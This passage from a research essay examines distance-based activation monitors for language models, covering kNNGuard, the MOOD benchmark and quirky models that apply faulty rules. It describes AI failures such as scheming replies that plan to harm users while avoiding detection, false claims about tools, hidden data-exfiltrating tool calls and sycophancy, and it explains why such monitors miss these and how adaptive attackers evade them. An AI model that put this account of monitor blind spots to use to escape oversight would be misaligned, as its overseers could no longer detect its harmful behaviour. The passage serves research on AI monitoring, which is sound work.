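Abdelfattah and colleagues tested kNNGuard in six domains: instructions to a coding assistant, code outputs, medical prompts, general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Its average F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flagged prompts that belong to the forbidden class, was 87.4%. Nvidia's Topic Guard, a classifier fine-tuned to keep conversations on topic, averaged 82.7%. The false-positive rate and the rate of missed cases added up to 26.3% for kNNGuard and 44.2% for Topic Guard. kNNGuard took 47 milliseconds per prompt and Topic Guard took 126. A fine-tuned safety classifier had an F1 score of 79.2% and took 455 milliseconds, but they ran it only on the domains relevant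 to it, so the averages are not fully comparable.

kNNGuard's performance also varied widely between domains. Its F1 scores were 99.1% on code instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts, with false-positive rates of at most 0.9%. The overall mean was 87.4%, so the three safety and security domains must have averaged about 77%. kNNGuard is therefore much more reliable at recognising off-topic requests than dangerous ones. Ronchetti's results on short prompts fit this pattern. On a benchmark of harmful content, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.81 with one small model and 0.75 with another.

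Abdelfattah and colleagues accept that the security domains are harder. They write that no guardrail is best for every domain and threat, so operators should test theirs as deployed and combine it with other controls. Their six domains are separate tasks with separate banks, so the results show that the method adapts once somebody has labelled new examples, but not how well an existing bank works after a change that nobody has noticed. They also report no results against an adaptive attacker, since the jailbreak and injection tests use collected prompts.

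## Two objections of principle to scoring by distance

A better encoder or a cleaner reference set might have improved any of the results above, but two objections would remain. First, distance measures how unfamiliar an activation is, which may have little to do with how harmful the behaviour is. Second, a monitor applies a fixed test, so someone who knows the test can look for harmful inputs that pass it.

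### Unfamiliarity and harm

Feng and colleagues, who favour distance monitors, concede that not everything unusual is unsafe. They write that a guard model judges whether an input is safe, while a distance score measures how familiar it is. They reply that developers can check unusual inputs and add the harmless ones to the reference data, and that some false alarms may be worth accepting to catch a catastrophic failure. Neither point addresses harmful inputs that look familiar.

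In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that distance is not even a reliable test of unfamiliarity. They trained an image network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then gave it pictures of dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to represent what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its activations for dogs fell among those for cats, and no distance formula can recover a difference that the activations do not contain.

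Language models learn from far more varied data, so they should represent far more distinctions. Li and colleagues tested how much scale helps. They trained a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, although a real monitor would not have the unfamiliar ones, and treated its remaining error as the lowest error any distance method could reach. On pictures of new classes that resemble the familiar ones, this minimum fell slowly as networks grew and was still above 5% for the largest one. The true minimum may be lower, because a linear classifier only approximates the best possible detector.

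Even when the activations contain the difference, it may lie in a few directions out of thousands. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on benign inputs, and harmful behaviour shifts one of them by 3. A classifier that used only that coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the 4,096 squared coordinates. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2 on benign inputs, so the sum has mean 4,096 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\times 4096}\approx 90$. The shift adds 9 on average, a tenth of the standard deviation, so the AUROC is only 0.53.

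Li and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. When they kept only the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) that worked best for detecting a given set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those components requires access to the unfamiliar images, and the components that worked well for one set made detection worse for others.

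The underlying difficulty is that a reference set of benign examples supplies only half of the necessary information. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an activation $h$ comes from harmful behaviour are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{harmful}\mid h)}{\Pr(\text{benign}\mid h)} = \frac{p(h\mid\text{harmful})}{p(h\mid\text{benign})}\cdot\frac{\Pr(\text{harmful})}{\Pr(\text{benign})}.$$

A distance monitor estimates $p(h\mid\text{benign})$ but not $p(h\mid\text{harmful})$, so a more accurate estimate of the first can make detection worse. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar data follow one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring points by their distance from 0, the true centre of the familiar data, gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data very poorly, but scoring points by their distance from that centre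 gives 0.92, because larger values then always count as more suspicious. Li and colleagues found the same effect in the activations of a standard image network. As they moved the covariance matrix from its best estimate towards the identity matrix, the fit to familiar pictures got worse and detection steadily improved.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a more general limit. For practically any score, there are unfamiliar distributions on which it does no better than chance, even if it uses the exact distribution of the familiar data. This is because a score reduces each input to one number, and two different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of scores. For example, benign activations might surround the mean on all sides, while harmful ones all lie on one side but have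 the same distribution of Mahalanobis distances. A simple classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but the distance monitor would have an AUROC of 0.5.

These results show that no monitor works against every conceivable kind of harm, but they leave open whether one could work against the kinds that occur. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems but note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a detector can learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar points, using familiar examples alone, if every unfamiliar point lies more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. Without such a gap, the two groups can lie arbitrarily close together even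 if they never overlap, and no finite sample shows where one ends. Their procedure amounts to a nearest-neighbour monitor with $k=1$, which accepts a new point only if it lies within $\tau$ of a stored example.

This is the best theoretical support for distance monitors, but it requires stored examples within $\tau$ of nearly all benign inputs, and the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions that benign activations fill. It also assumes the gap that Li and colleagues did not find between cats and dogs.

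### Density depends on the coordinates

Ranking activations by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by their density under a Gaussian. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes a problem with density that remains even when the density is known exactly. Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so stretching or squeezing the axes changes it.

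A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let $x$ lie between 0 and 1 with density $p_X(x) = 2x$, so that values near 1 are common and values near 0 are rare. If we describe the same data by a new coordinate $z = f(x)$, where $f$ is increasing, each small interval keeps its probability but changes its length, and the density becomes

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{f'(x)}.$$

| Coordinate | Density at the point x = 0.1 | Density at the point x = 0.9 |
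|---|---|---|
| $z = x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $z = x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $z = x^3$ | 6.7 | 0.74 |

The first point looks unusual in the original coordinate. After squaring, both points look equally normal, and after cubing, the second looks unusual instead. The data have not changed, and the chance that $x$ is below 0.1 is 1% in every row. But cubing squeezes the interval from 0 to 0.1 into one of length 0.001, which makes the density there high.

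Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, whether a point counts as an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates, since an invertible change of coordinates neither adds nor removes information. They prove that density depends on the coordinates so strongly that a suitable continuous, invertible change can produce practically any ranking of the points. Forcing the activations into a standard shape does not solve this, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can swap an ordinary point with an outlier and still leave the distribution exactly Gaussian.

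Mahalanobis distance passes part of this test. If every activation $h$ becomes $Ah+b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and engineers recompute the mean and covariance, then $\mu$ becomes $A\mu+b$ and $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. The new squared distance is

$$(h-\mu)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A\,(h-\mu) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

the same as before. This depends on using the plain covariance matrix. Shrinkage breaks it, because adding $\lambda I$ treats the current units as meaningful. A kNN score based on Euclidean distance can also change when someone merely rescales one coordinate.

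A nonlinear change of coordinates can change which inputs look most unusual, even if the Mahalanobis distance is refitted afterward. Suppose a reference set contains the values 1, 10 and 100, with mean 37 and standard deviation 44.7. The value 0.01 is 0.8 standard deviations from the mean and 150 is 2.5, so 150 is more unusual. In base-10 logarithms, the reference values become 0, 1 and 2, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.82. On this scale, 0.01 is 3.7 standard deviations from the mean and 150 is only 1.4, so 0.01 is more unusual. The layers of a neural network also apply nonlinear transformations, so monitors on layers 10 and 20 can rank the same inputs differently, even if both have unlimited reference data.

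The objection has limits in practice. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design input features to mislead a density-based method, and training gives a network's activations a structure that arbitrary coordinates lack. Still, when engineers choose a network and layer, they assume something about what harm will look like, and they need evidence for that assumption. The choice matters a good deal, since Feng and colleagues' distance score helped far more when it used activations from their guard model than when it used those from the pretrained network.

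Le Lan and Dinh favour making the assumption explicit, for example by scoring the ratio of two densities, one for normal cases and one for anomalies. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Hua and colleagues use a contrastive score that subtracts one squared Mahalanobis distance from another. Apart from a constant, this score is the logarithm of such a ratio for two fitted Gaussians. However, the ratio is exactly preserved only for the true densities, because Gaussians refitted after a nonlinear change of coordinates describe different distributions from the original ones.

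A ratio also requires a guess about the anomalies, and Li and colleagues found that such guesses may not carry over to new cases. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Adding known jailbreaks to a monitor will probably help most against similar jailbreaks.

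### Too close to the mean

Benign activations concentrate in the thin shell that Ganguly and colleagues exploited in T3, so an activation at the mean is abnormal even though density is highest there. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, benign activations lie about 64 units from the mean, and an activation exactly at the mean has a squared distance 45 standard deviations below the average. Yet a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate, which flags squared distances above about 4,310, would give this activation the lowest possible anomaly score.

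Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected this effect behind a puzzling failure in image models. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to their own training data. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed checking whether an input lies in the typical set, the region that contains nearly all the probability, instead of checking whether its density is high. Their test compares $-\log p$ with its average and flags large differences in either direction. For a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions and a single input, it flags an activation when

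$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|D(h)^2 - d\big| > \epsilon.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, split evenly between the two sides, the test flags squared distances below about 3,870 or above about 4,330. The upper limit is only slightly higher than it would be without a lower one, so the test can also catch activations near the mean while losing very little sensitivity to distant ones. A distance monitor should therefore include a lower threshold unless there is a good reason to leave it out.

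Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the two-sided test can also miss unfamiliar data whose typical set lies inside the model's. Li and colleagues object that the choice of what to measure is arbitrary. One could equally check the average of the 4,096 coordinates, which on benign inputs is close to 0 with a standard deviation of 1/64. By that measure, the mean activation is normal. An activation with every coordinate equal to 1 has a squared distance of exactly 4,096 and passes the two-sided test, although its average is 64 standard deviations too high.

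Researchers also disagree about whether the house-number result is an estimation error. Zhang and colleagues think the models estimated the density badly. They would not expect a house number in a collection of animals and vehicles, however large, so its true density there should be zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption, because adding even slight random noise to the photographs gives every picture a nonzero density. The dispute matters less for monitors than for image models, since nobody expects a single Gaussian to describe a language model's activations exactly.

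In practice, the shell may be thicker than the calculation suggests. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the argument is difficult to extend beyond simple cases such as independent coordinates. If the overall size of activations varied by 10% from one benign input to the next, squared distances would vary by about 800 instead of 90. Feng and colleagues' typical distances of 50 to 100 are about the right size for activations of a few thousand numbers. Their range is much wider than independence would give, although it may cover several models and kinds of conversation. Engineers should therefore set both thresholds from held-out benign inputs, not from the formula.

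### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Adding a lower threshold does not help against someone who knows both thresholds. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) found that, on images, a Mahalanobis detector caught every attack that wasn't designed to evade it, but an adaptive attacker evaded it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It proves that, with unlimited computing time, detecting an altered image is as hard as classifying it correctly, up to a factor of two in the size of the alteration. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier.

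The theorem concerns a classifier that can also refuse to answer, which Tramèr calls a detector. It is robust on a picture $x$ up to size $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within distance $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects the input. From any such detector one can build a classifier that never refuses. Given a possibly altered picture $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

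1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all pictures within distance $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, output a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ up to size $\epsilon$, and an attacker has altered $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is well within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search will find something, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find another picture $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

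$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon .$$

The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted $x'$, so the label of $x'$ is also right. The third step is never needed. The new classifier is therefore correct on every picture where the detector was robust, for alterations up to half as large.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a transmitter sends each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. It can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid message. The theorem also holds in reverse, so a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust up to $\epsilon$, although this detector may reject some unaltered pictures.

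The second step, searching every picture within some distance, is computationally intractable for a neural network, so nobody can use the construction in practice. But it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robust classification more than computing power does, so a detector that implies a far better classifier should arouse suspicion even if that classifier would be too slow to use.

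Tramèr applied this check to fourteen published detectors. For twelve of them, including the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, the reported results implied a classifier much more robust than any that existed. On small colour pictures with pixel values from 0 to 255, the Mahalanobis detector's results for changes of up to 20 per pixel implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy for changes of up to 10. The best real classifier reached 59%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against attacks that ignored them, and later work broke several of them.

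Results for methods with provable robustness closely match the theorem. On the same kind of images, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4, and one detector had 37% for changes of up to 8.

The theorem shows that adding an option to reject inputs doesn't avoid the difficulty of robust classification, which researchers have found very hard. It doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. Human vision presumably copes with small alterations, so robust classifiers can exist, and then so can robust detectors. For distance monitors on image classifiers, the theorem is still a strong reason to disbelieve high detection rates until somebody has seriously tried to evade the monitors.

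### When harm itself changes the activations

The theorem is harder to apply to language models. It assumes that the size of an alteration behaves like a distance and that every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ has the same correct label as $x$. Small changes to a picture satisfy both conditions. With text, changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous, while a jailbreak may differ from the plain request by hundreds of words. A monitor that detects jailbreaks well therefore does not imply that an implausibly good classifier exists.

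The attacker's task also differs, because any wrong label is enough to fool an image classifier, while defeating a monitor on a language model requires an input that both makes the model behave harmfully and gets a low score. Let $H$ be the set of inputs that lead to harmful behaviour and $A$ the set of inputs that the monitor accepts. If harmful behaviour always raises the score above the threshold, $H$ and $A$ do not overlap, so even an attacker who knows the monitor and searches all of $A$ will not find a harmful input. Tramèr's proof does not show that $H$ and $A$ overlap.

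Harmful behaviour must differ from harmless behaviour somewhere in the model's activations. The model computes its output from them, so if all of them were identical for two inputs, its next token would have the same probabilities in both cases. But a distance monitor typically checks one token's activations at one or a few layers. Later layers also use the activations of earlier tokens, so two conversations can match at the token the monitor checks and still lead to different replies.

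The monitor also accepts any activations close enough to the reference set, which in many dimensions allows large changes. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, harmful behaviour would have to shift a single coordinate by about 15 standard deviations for the monitor to catch half of the cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. Harmful behaviour could therefore cause a large and consistent change in the activations and still go undetected. A classifier trained on that one coordinate could detect a much smaller shift, but somebody would first have to know which coordinate to use, and an attacker could study that fixed test too.

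### The four disputed questions

The two objections show how distance monitors can fail, but not how often real ones do. Whether they are useful depends on four questions of fact:

- Does harm look unusual? Garov and Chaudhuri's positive result requires a gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases. Harmful activations may instead lie among the benign ones, or differ from them in too few directions to affect the distance much.
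- Can the reference set keep up? Feng and colleagues' answer to false alarms assumes that developers can find, check and add new harmless examples about as fast as people find new uses for the system.
- What does evasion cost an attacker? Harmful inputs with low scores may exist but be expensive to find, require access to the model's internals, or produce replies too poor to be of use.
- Does training the model remove the signal? A gap between harmful and harmless activations in today's model may shrink when developers retrain it, or someone who tampers with the model may close it deliberately.

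## Do harmful responses have unusual activations?

A fair test needs failures that weren't in the monitor's training data. These are hard to find, because developers have trained their guard models on large collections of known failures, and any new failure that researchers publish will probably end up in the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a restricted collection of conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. On their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a distance score helped detect some unfamiliar failures, mostly ones whose text also looks odd, but missed nearly all cases of others.

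### Seven kinds of failure kept out of training

Feng and colleagues trained the guard model on 85,164 labelled conversations. To make them, they took prompts from the hh-rlhf dataset, prompted a language model to answer with a chosen degree of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful each answer was. The Mahalanobis detector was fitted only to the trained guard model's activations on the safe conversations.

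Four of the held-out kinds have unusual prompts: jailbreaks, insecure code, and two forms of deception about tools (programs that the assistant can run). In the deceptive cases, the assistant either claims that a tool worked when it failed or didn't exist, or secretly makes an extra call, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger. The other three kinds pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies. In "scheming" replies, the assistant writes out a plan to harm the user while avoiding detection. "Controlling" replies steer users towards acts that will hurt them, and sycophantic replies offer extreme flattery.

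To check whether the guard model's training data already contained the seven kinds of failure, Feng and colleagues had a language model search a sample of the training conversations for each one. It found six of the kinds in less than 3% of the conversations, and the researchers attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. It found controlling replies in 7.8%, so that kind may not have been entirely new to the guard model.

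The table shows the recall of two guard models at a false-positive rate of 1%, alone and with Mahalanobis distance added. Feng and colleagues made one from each of two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-32B.

| Kind of conversation | Gemma guard alone | Gemma with distance | Qwen guard alone | Qwen with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.3% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 32.0% | 54.2% |
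| Tool deception (missing or failed tool) | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Tool deception (hidden call) | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 24.8% | 43.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 55.7% | 62.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 86.3% | 92.5% |
| Mean of the seven held-out kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 28.5% | 37.1% |

The published averages for Gemma, 38.8% without the distance score and 44.8% with it, are higher than those in the last row because they include the familiar unsafe conversations. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms would gain little from the distance score. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it raised the published average only from 33.7% to 34.9%, while at 2% the average rose from 44.1% to 56.3%.

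### Odd text or harmful behaviour

Jailbreaks and scheming account for about 60% of Gemma's improvement on the held-out kinds, and both have a distinctive form. Many of the jailbreaks encode the request or surround it with irrelevant text. The scheming replies contain a passage in which the assistant reasons to itself before answering, which a harmless reply to the same prompt would not normally have. Feng and colleagues made sure that the held-out conversations can't be identified by their length or reading difficulty, but these measures don't capture format.

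In one of MOOD's jailbreak examples, the prompt is encoded and the reply is an ordinary description of an aircraft's navigation systems. MOOD counts it as a success if a monitor flags this conversation, although the reply contains nothing dangerous. Separating the effect of format from the effect of harm would require harmless conversations in the same formats, such as encoded requests for recipes or honest replies with visible reasoning, but MOOD has none. Its only unfamiliar harmless set is conversations in Swahili, and the combined monitor flagged nearly all of them.

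The sycophantic and controlling replies make a cleaner test because they are ordinary prose in answer to ordinary prompts. The distance score added 3.9 and 5.1 percentage points on these replies for Gemma, and slightly over 6 points on each for Qwen. So harmful content seems to leave a modest signal of its own.

Feng and colleagues also tried perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Adding perplexity instead of Mahalanobis distance to Gemma's guard model gave a published average of 43.1%, and adding both gave 45.7%. Perplexity did better on sycophancy, with a recall of 58.6%, because flattery makes many words in a reply surprising. It did worse than the guard model alone on tool deception. A false claim that a tool worked may contain only a few surprising words, which have little effect on the average over the whole conversation.

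### Why some failures went unnoticed

To understand the misses, Feng and colleagues plotted the Qwen guard model's activations along their main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line, which they call the safe-unsafe axis. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay near this line, although the guard model had not been trained on those kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues suggest that a network can lose distinctions that its training did not require. A guard model only has to judge how unsafe a conversation is, so it may represent a new kind of failure as another point between safe and unsafe, with an ordinary distance score.

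They add that the distance score helped most on the kinds of failure furthest from the line, tool deception and insecure code. This is true of relative changes, where the rise from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code counts as an infinite improvement. In percentage points, however, the score added more for sycophancy and controlling replies than for any of the three kinds furthest from the line. The monitor therefore nearly always missed the failures that look most unusual in the plot, and collapse onto the safe-unsafe axis cannot explain those misses.

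One possible reason is that a gap that looks large in a plot of the main directions of variation may be only a few standard deviations wide, and so add little to a Mahalanobis distance. Another possible reason is that the scores are added together. Feng and colleagues wanted to flag a conversation if it looked either unsafe or unfamiliar, but a guard score that strongly indicates "safe" can cancel a large distance. Suppose the distance has a weight of 0.1 and the threshold is 3. An ordinary harmless conversation with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 1. A strange tool call with a guard score of −8 and a distance of 90 also gets 1, so it isn't flagged. The published results give the distance score only in combination with other scores, so they don't show which explanation is right.

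Collapse itself is plausible, and there is a theory of it for image networks. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, consider a network that learns from pictures of a single type, such as X-rays. They assume that training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y),$$

where $x$ is the picture, $z$ the network's representation of it, $y$ the correct label, and $I$ the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term is the cost of storing information and the second is the reward for predicting the label. Suppose a picture carries one bit about the disease and three independent bits that identify it as an X-ray. A representation with all four bits has a loss of $4-\beta$, while one with only the disease bit has a loss of $1-\beta$. The best representation therefore contains no trace of what makes the picture an X-ray,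 and a distance score based on it cannot tell that a photograph of a dog is not one.

Real networks compress less completely than this, but Yang and colleagues found that the problem occurs in practice. A detector on a network trained on medical images accepted 53% of pictures of handwritten digits, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the medical images. A nearest-neighbour score on a general pretrained network accepted an average of only 0.9% of pictures from outside the training domain. But it accepted 79.7% of pictures of unfamiliar classes within the domain, because the general network had not learned to make the fine distinctions needed there.

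The same remedy did little on MOOD, where distances in the pretrained Gemma network barely raised average recall and left recall on insecure code at 0%. If guard training had erased the signs of insecure code, the pretrained network should still have them. They may have been there but had little effect on the distance, or the distance score may have had too little weight for them to matter. Either way, collapse during guard training is at best part of the explanation.

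Labelled examples of a related failure helped much more than the distance score. When Feng and colleagues added conversations with hidden tool calls to the Gemma guard model's training data, its recall on deception about missing or failed tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. The distance score had raised it to only 2.7%. The network could evidently represent this deception once training required it to. But the guard model still caught only 1.9% of insecure code cases after training on all six other kinds of failure.

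### Larger models

Distance scores might improve with network size if larger networks represent more distinctions. Guard models made from Qwen2.5 networks with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters had published average recall of 29.3%, 32.0% and 36.0%. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 34.1%, 38.4% and 43.6%, so the benefit grew slightly with size. With both distance and perplexity added, the smallest guard model reached 36.7%, just above the 36.0% for the largest guard model alone, which is about 20 times its size. Its advantage came from the held-out failures, where it averaged 29.9% against 28.5%. On familiar unsafe conversations, it caught 84.2%, fewer than the large guard model's 88.6%.

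Feng and colleagues expect the trend to continue in much larger models, but their results for the Gemma family are less encouraging. When the Gemma model grew from 9 to 27 billion parameters, the guard model alone improved from 38.8% to 40.4%, but the guard model with Mahalanobis distance fell from 44.8% to 43.0%, and with both additions it fell from 45.7% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. That may be right, but the settings they used must then have harmed the unfamiliarity scores without preventing the guard model from improving. On all six models, the guard model and distance score together caught less than 10% of each kind of tool deception and less than 10% of insecure code.

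### Models that follow a faulty rule for certain names

MOOD's monitors read finished conversations. Johnston and colleagues looked for a signal inside the monitored model, using models that answer correctly for "Alice-like" names and apply a faulty rule for "Bob-like" ones. The tasks come from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), who chose faulty rules that resemble plausible mistakes. For example, the model judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by checking whether it lies east of Greenwich. In the addition task, it accepts a sum if the first digit is one too high.

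Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each task. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter and the test questions from the hardest. The test used twelve new names of each type, so both normal and anomalous cases contained names the detector had never seen.

Averaged over tasks, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with that around its neighbours, scored 0.846 and 0.762. Both methods' scores varied widely between tasks. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the five arithmetic tasks, but 0.54 on judging the sentiment of reviews and 0.49 on questions about city populations. On Mistral, local outlier factor scored 0.99 on populations, but 0.66 on sentiment and 0.51 on deciding whether one sentence implies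 another.

Llama's averages also include three tasks on which it had not learned to behave differently for the two types of name, so there was no faulty behaviour to detect. Without these tasks, the average would be 0.857 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.843 for local outlier factor. The failures on sentiment and populations remain, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule on those tasks. EleutherAI's research group, which ran these experiments, described Llama's behaviour on the difficult tasks in *MAD research update 2* as less pronounced than Mistral's but still "unambiguously quirky". The group called the results discouraging and gave this work a lower priority.

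### When the signal is large enough

The geometry of the activations predicts fairly well where the detectors succeed. Johnston and colleagues measured the separation between the two types of case at each layer as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between their average activations divided by the total variance of all the test activations. No detector did well where $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1.

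The example with 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, shows why the change is so abrupt. The total variance is about 4,096, so $S = 0.01$ corresponds to a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations in a single direction. A classifier given this direction would make almost no mistakes. But the shift adds only 41 to a squared Mahalanobis distance whose standard deviation across inputs is about 90, and the AUROC is 0.63. At $S = 0.1$ the shift adds more than 400, and the AUROC is 0.999. The coordinates of real activations are not independent, but in the experiments detection also goes from failing to succeeding roughly between these two values of $S$.

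Distance is useful for detecting a harmful response when the response moves the activations a lot compared with their total variation, but a consistent shift alone isn't enough. The model's behaviour is a poor guide to how far its activations move. EleutherAI found only a weak correlation between how far apart the activations were and how differently the model answered for the two types of name.

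### Detecting the name

A strong signal may have little to do with the faulty rule. Mallen and colleagues used only two names, Alice and Bob, and their detectors reached an average AUROC of up to 0.95. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that a detector could solve that version of the task perfectly by detecting which name was in the prompt, so Johnston and colleagues added more names. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance then did no better on any task except modular addition (addition in which the total wraps around, as on a clock) and much worse on many, so a good part of the original success apparently came from the name.

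The extra names may not have removed the problem. Johnston and colleagues report that Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule on some tasks, including modular addition, where it behaved almost the same with both types of name. Yet local outlier factor separated the two types on that task with an AUROC of 0.999. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning had taught the model which names belong together, even though it did not act on the difference, and that the detector picked up this grouping.

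Results on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer fit the same explanation. For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the rule gives a wrong answer. Christiano would want this from a detector that recognises a new mechanism behind an ordinary output, but a detector that recognises the type of name would do equally well on both. Telling the two explanations apart would require a model that can distinguish the two groups of names but applies the same reasoning to both. Mistral on modular addition comes close to this.

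The change from easy to hard questions could also have caused detection errors. In the science task, "true" was the correct answer to over 99% of the easy questions and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones, and none of the detectors did well. The population task had a similar imbalance, yet detection on Mistral was nearly perfect. This may be because, in EleutherAI's plots of a middle layer, the type of name separated the activations along one direction while the change in difficulty moved them along another. The change in difficulty would then affect normal and anomalous cases alike, without disturbing their ranking.

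However, a monitor can rank responses well and still lack a threshold that works in practice. If every squared distance is 100 higher on hard questions than on easy ones, the AUROC among the hard questions stays the same, but a threshold set on easy questions may flag all the hard ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold could be difficult when the reference set contains only easy cases.

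### Detectors that fail on the same tasks

Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor are unlikely to cover each other's weaknesses, because they do well and badly on the same tasks and layers. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two detectors' AUROCs over many combinations of task and layer. The correlation was even higher, 0.99, between Mahalanobis distance and a count of new features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features.

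Two detectors with the same AUROC can still make different mistakes on individual inputs, and then averaging their scores would help. How much depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their scores for individual inputs of the same type. If both detectors are equally good and their scores follow bell curves, averaging multiplies the gap between normal and anomalous cases, in standard deviations, by

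$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

Averaging the scores of two detectors that each have an AUROC of 0.816 would give an AUROC of 0.818 if the correlation $\rho$ between their scores were 0.97, and 0.843 if it were 0.60. Nobody has published $\rho$ for these detectors, but it is probably high because both measure distances between the same activations.

Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) contributed to the model's yes-or-no answer, and looked for outliers among these contributions. This comes closer to Christiano's idea of checking how the model reached its answer. The correlation with Mahalanobis distance on activations was only 0.60, and results differed between tasks. When Mistral had to decide whether one sentence implies another, local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with the contributions and 0.513 with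 the activations.

Simple combinations still did not improve the average AUROC. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, Mahalanobis distance on activations alone had an AUROC of 0.871. Joining the two kinds of data before scoring gave 0.850, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843. On tasks where only one detector works, averaging adds noise from the other. Using the better detector for each task would avoid this, but an operator who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect can't tell in advance which detector will be better.

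### Harmful or merely new

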